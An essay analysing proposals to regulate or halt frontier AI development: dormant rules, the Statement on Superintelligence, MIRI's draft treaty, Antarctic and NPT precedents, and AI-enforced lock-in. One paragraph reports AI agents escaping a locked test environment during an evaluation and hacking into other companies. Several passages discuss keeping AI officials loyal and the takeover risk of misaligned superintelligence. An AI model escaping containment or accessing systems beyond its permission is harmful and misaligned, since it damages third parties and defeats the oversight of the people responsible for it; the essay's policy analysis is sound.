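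One objection to waiting is that binding rules may come too late. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They are writing about the capacity to regulate, but the same may be true of the rules. Even an agency with excellent staff can't stop a release unless the rules give it that power. By the time the danger is clear, the companies may be richer and harder to regulate, and somebody may already have published the weights of a dangerous model.

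Their answer would presumably be that the agency should already have "appropriately flexible authorities" by then. If these cover only gathering information and testing models, a government that finds a serious danger must still pass a new law. The cybersecurity act is a discouraging precedent, since Congress let it lapse even though the White House and most of the affected companies wanted to keep it. If the authorities include a power to block a release, companies will fight over that power now, and the plan loses some of its appeal as a modest step that both optimists and pessimists can accept.

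A legislature could partly address the problem by passing a dormant rule. The statute would set out safeguards and penalties that would apply only once an agency found that a model had a specified dangerous ability. Until then, the rule would cost companies little, and the agency would not have to wait for a vote to trigger it. But the agency would be under great pressure not to make the finding, as Karnofsky was at Anthropic. The statute could reduce that pressure by letting independent evaluators trigger the rule provisionally and requiring the agency to publish evidence if it overrules them.

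## Proposals to halt frontier development, and the terms on which a halt could end

Under a halt, developers must stop until somebody finds that it is safe to continue, whereas a dormant rule leaves them free until somebody finds that a model is dangerous. How long a halt lasts therefore depends largely on who decides that it is safe to continue and what happens if they can't agree. Amodei rejects a full halt in favor of his waiting period, but others have called for a halt, and some have drafted terms for one.

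### Two conditions and nobody to judge them

The shortest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

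Signatories of the statement on superintelligence disagree about how much it would stop. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. Mowshowitz, who also signed, reads it more narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks it would forbid only work with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence, and would not affect ordinary AI development for the next few years.

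A survey could show whether scientists agree, but someone would have to decide whom to ask and how much risk counts as safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others must have given a lower figure, but a majority putting the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent would hardly be a consensus that superintelligence is safe. Many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that would profit from ending the prohibition, while many of the independent ones took up AI safety because they were already worried.

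Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. Opinion would have to shift in favour of development before the prohibition could be lifted, but the statement doesn't say by how much or in which countries, so it would be no easier to certify that this condition had been met. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that few technologies have threatened to kill everyone.

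Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but a ban "until proven safe" troubled him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had thought the "until proven safe" condition was a concession to people like Ball. Ball has a point, since a strict ban could keep researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to lift it.

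Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable defence of a short public statement, but the campaign against child labour didn't need exit terms, because nobody planned to lift the ban if experts came to agree that child labour was safe.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have tried to write down what such a prohibition would involve. Their draft has fifteen articles and includes many calculations. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

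The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. For existing models, the draft bans further training above 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

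A limit on training operations alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, more than developers used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. It allows research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, to continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

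To verify compliance, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations to check that the owners had described them truthfully. They could also interview researchers, and anyone who reported a violation could seek asylum abroad.

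A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. But an inspection would need the consent of every member of the draft treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which both governments are expected to use anyway under the draft.

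The draft may already be out of date. It controls training much more tightly than use, because in 2025 existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues say that once models can substantially automate that research, governments will have to control how people use them too, which requires more invasive inspection. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this point has arrived or is close.

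### Who could end the halt, and who could leave

The draft treaty lasts indefinitely. The accompanying report suggests that governments might lift the halt once researchers had solved alignment problems successfully for years and agreed on which methods work, and once there were strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI with care. However, none of the treaty's fifteen articles obliges anyone to end the halt when these conditions are met.

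The treaty's definition of superintelligence covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still have that ability, so the first article would forbid it even after alignment was solved, unless the treaty were amended.

Only the Executive Council can adopt an amendment, and its members must agree unanimously. The amendment then takes effect for every country in the treaty, including those with no seat on the Council. The unanimity rule protects the halt if one of the two governments on the Council comes under pressure to drop it. If both do, perhaps because a recession has made them eager for growth, they could end the halt within a day, and the other countries that had relied on it would have no say.

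The draft makes technical changes easier. A technical body proposes new computing thresholds and revises the list of restricted research, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. When waiting would be dangerous, the body's director can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The director can therefore respond quickly to an unexpected breakthrough, though one government could still undo the response a month later.

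A country may leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, supervised by the remaining countries. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining countries may impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. In effect, most countries could leave the treaty but would still have to observe the halt. It's less clear who could impose these terms on the United States or China.

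### Tools for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

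Tools for monitoring chips would matter for ending a halt as well as for starting one. Suppose governments wanted to raise a training limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 operations and see what happened. Without monitoring, no government could tell whether the others had stopped at the new limit, so each might prefer to keep the halt or abandon it completely. If they could monitor chips, they could relax the limit in steps.

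The letter leaves open who would decide that slowing down had become necessary. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were less patient. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to work together on slowing down and said coordination was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Under their request, the companies would judge for themselves when they had made enough progress on safety.

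### Two mistakes that may be hard to undo

The best argument for making a halt the default is that governments can still lift a halt that has lasted five years too long, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, because it could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of this is far too high, and that governments routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

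A rule about releases might also take effect too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents did this during an evaluation, so a safeguard that applied only when customers gained access would not have stopped them. The damage was recoverable, and OpenAI could pause its training afterwards. Still, the incident supports the claim that the danger may come before anyone decides to release a model.

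Opponents answer that a mistaken halt would be hard to lift in practice. The people who would gain include patients who might be cured by technology that doesn't exist yet, and they can hardly organise to demand it. Inspectors would have jobs to protect, and companies that owned the best permitted models might be content to keep newcomers out. Meanwhile, the losses from delay would continue, and chips and algorithms accumulated during the halt could make a late restart more abrupt.

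Opponents also fear that only careful developers would stop. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that research would move to less regulated countries and that China would press ahead. Scher and colleagues largely accept this as an argument against a partial halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. They conclude that the halt must cover every country.

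These two objections call for opposite remedies. Governments can give an international body more inspectors, better surveillance and the right to use force to stop reckless developers from ignoring a halt. But the stronger that body becomes, the harder it may be to dissolve. Ball's main worry about the Statement on Superintelligence was that a workable version would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, raises the related fear that the United States and China might build superintelligence themselves and forbid everyone else to do so, by force if necessary. A council of two could gradually reach the same result if its members allowed themselves exceptions.

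### A mining ban that outlasts its review date

In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed to ban mining there, except for scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998. Until 2048, they can change it only if every country with voting rights agrees.

The ban on Antarctic mining has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. From that year, any voting country may call a conference to review the agreement. The conference can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991, and all 26 must then ratify it. Even then, mining remains banned until a binding legal regime exists for deciding which mining is acceptable and on what conditions. If a change has not taken effect three years after the conference adopted it, any country may give notice and leave the agreement two years later. The United States had insisted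 on a way out of this kind.

Requiring everyone's consent makes a rule very hard to change. Suppose a halt has become a clear mistake, and each government that must consent has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing in any given year. If governments decide independently, two have a 64 per cent chance of both agreeing in a given year and would take about a year and a half on average. Twenty-six have a 0.3 per cent chance and would take over 300 years. Real governments watch the same evidence and bargain, so these figures exaggerate the delay. But they show why Scher and colleagues want few countries on the council, and why each new seat would make both changes made under pressure and warranted corrections less likely.

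The Antarctic mining ban has lasted almost 29 years, though critics accuse Russia of using the ban's exemption for research to look for oil, which Russia denies. The ban shows that governments can keep a strict prohibition for a generation, but it's weak evidence that a prohibition would survive commercial pressure. Nobody had a profitable mine to close in 1991, and oil and minerals have remained much easier to extract elsewhere. A halt to frontier AI would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies from its first day.

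The requirement for a replacement regime is a more useful model. An AI halt could likewise remain in force until governments had a working system of tests, inspections and licences. But a country that wanted a permanent halt could refuse to agree to any such system. Something similar happened in Antarctica, where governments completed a convention in 1988 that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France rejected it the following year, and it never took effect.

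### A treaty extended for ever, and one country that left

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Until then, countries without nuclear weapons could threaten to let the treaty lapse unless the nuclear powers made more progress on disarmament. They gave up that threat in return for promises and a stronger system of reviews every five years. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed text. Regular reviews therefore don't guarantee correction if the treaty continues even when they fail. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years, but it has the same weakness because the council need not adopt anything the other countries recommend.

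North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed didn't make it give up its programme.

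Even so, North Korea is the only one of about 190 members to have announced its withdrawal. Many others could have built nuclear weapons and did not, and Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets some of the credit. We can't tell how much it deserves, because alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged them. The right to leave may have strengthened the treaty by making governments more willing to join.

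Nuclear weapons and AI differ in how much harm one defector can do. North Korea's nuclear tests made its neighbours less safe but left most of the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty intact. MIRI believes a single misaligned superintelligence would be enough to cause human extinction, so its draft agreement requires a country to surrender its chips before it leaves. North Korea faced no such requirement when it left the treaty, and it kept its reactor and the plutonium it had produced.

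| Proposal or treaty | Who could end the restriction | What happens if they disagree | How a member could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unnamed judges of science and public opinion | Prohibition continues | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China together | Halt continues | Twelve months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters |
| Pacing the Frontier | Not applicable, as it requests no halt | Development continues | Not applicable |
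| Antarctic mining ban | All voting countries; after a review from 2048, all 26 original ones must ratify | Ban continues | Only if an agreed change fails to take effect |
| NPT | No procedure for ending it since 1995 | Treaty continues | Three months' notice |

### Whether AI could make an institution permanent

Treaties and the bodies that enforce them have so far depended on people, who die, change their minds and stop obeying orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can, could remove these limits. They concluded that an institution built on AGI could probably pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argued only that this is technically possible, not that it is likely or desirable.

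They first argue that an institution can keep many digital copies of its founding rules and use them to correct one another, so the text need never decay. The text alone can't settle every future case, but the institution could also store AI systems that the founders had trusted to interpret it. When a new question came up, it could run an original copy of one of these systems and ask for its judgement. A human court, by contrast, can only guess what the drafters of a two-hundred-year-old constitution would have said.

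The institution would then need staff who carry out those judgements. AI officials wouldn't grow old or hand over to a generation with different values, and the institution could compare them with their original versions and replace any that had changed. Finally, it would need enough power to defeat its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and let it defend itself. It could spread copies across many places so that no single disaster would destroy it.

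The third step, keeping the AI officials loyal, looks weakest. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly chance of failure below about one in 1.4 million. In theory, redundant checks can bring failure rates about that low. If six independent inspectors each miss a disloyal official one time in ten, all six will miss it only one time in a million. But six copies of the same AI system will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case six are no better than one. Systems with different designs would help, but if developers trained them on similar data by similar methods, they might still share a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

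This is a good reason to doubt the claim about millions of years, but a mistaken halt could do great harm in much less time. An institution with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, by which time most people now alive would have died.

Governments would create a body to enforce an AI halt because nobody knew how to make very capable AI reliably loyal. The body couldn't safely staff itself with such AI until that problem was solved, at which point the main reason for the halt would be gone. The danger of permanence would therefore be greatest near the end of the halt, when the body might have access to loyal AI while the rest of the world was still forbidden to build it. One of MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the halt is an internationally monitored AI project, and whoever ran that project could be in this position.

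The body might not need AGI. Today's systems can help read messages, watch cameras and flag unusual power use, and a halt that permitted existing models would permit these uses. They might let a small staff supervise thousands of researchers and data centres for decades. People would still be in charge and could change their minds, so this falls well short of what Finnveden and colleagues describe. But it would make enforcement cheaper, and governments find it easier to keep programmes that cost little.

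People who doubt that any institution could last so long most commonly point to competition. Rivals with better technology have overthrown most empires that tried to stay the same. But this institution would exist to stop rivals from acquiring the technology most likely to defeat it. Competition would protect the world from a permanent halt mainly if some developers could evade the halt, and in that case the halt would also fail to prevent the disaster it was meant to prevent.

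Disagreement among the members offers better protection against entrenchment if it can stop the institution from acting. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China check compliance separately, and neither has to trust the technical body. Each could withdraw its inspectors, money and army. That makes a joint institution harder to entrench than one under a single government. But if the two disagreed about whether to lift the halt, it would stay in place, and countries without a seat on the council could not change anything by disagreeing.

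In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists AI-enforced institutions among several ways that decisions made this century could shape the very long term, and he disputes the common view that such effects always fade. Scher and colleagues address the narrower worry that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They accept that its powers could be abused, but think continuing as now is more dangerous, because one company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. If they are right, refusing to create a halt authority wouldn't avoid the risk of lock-in, and might hand the same power to a private company with no treaty, review or second government to check it.

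A built-in review could reduce the danger if the reviewers had real power and didn't depend on the institution for their information. It would do little if the halt authority's own AI systems wrote the reports and advised on whether those systems were still needed. Governments could also let the authority's mandate expire while keeping the halt in force. Every ten years, for example, they might have to appoint a new body with different staff and different AI systems. No single organisation could then become permanent, and missing the deadline for a replacement wouldn't allow anyone to start training. However, the old body would need to keep its inspectors at work until the new one was ready, and it might try to prevent the new one from ever being ready.
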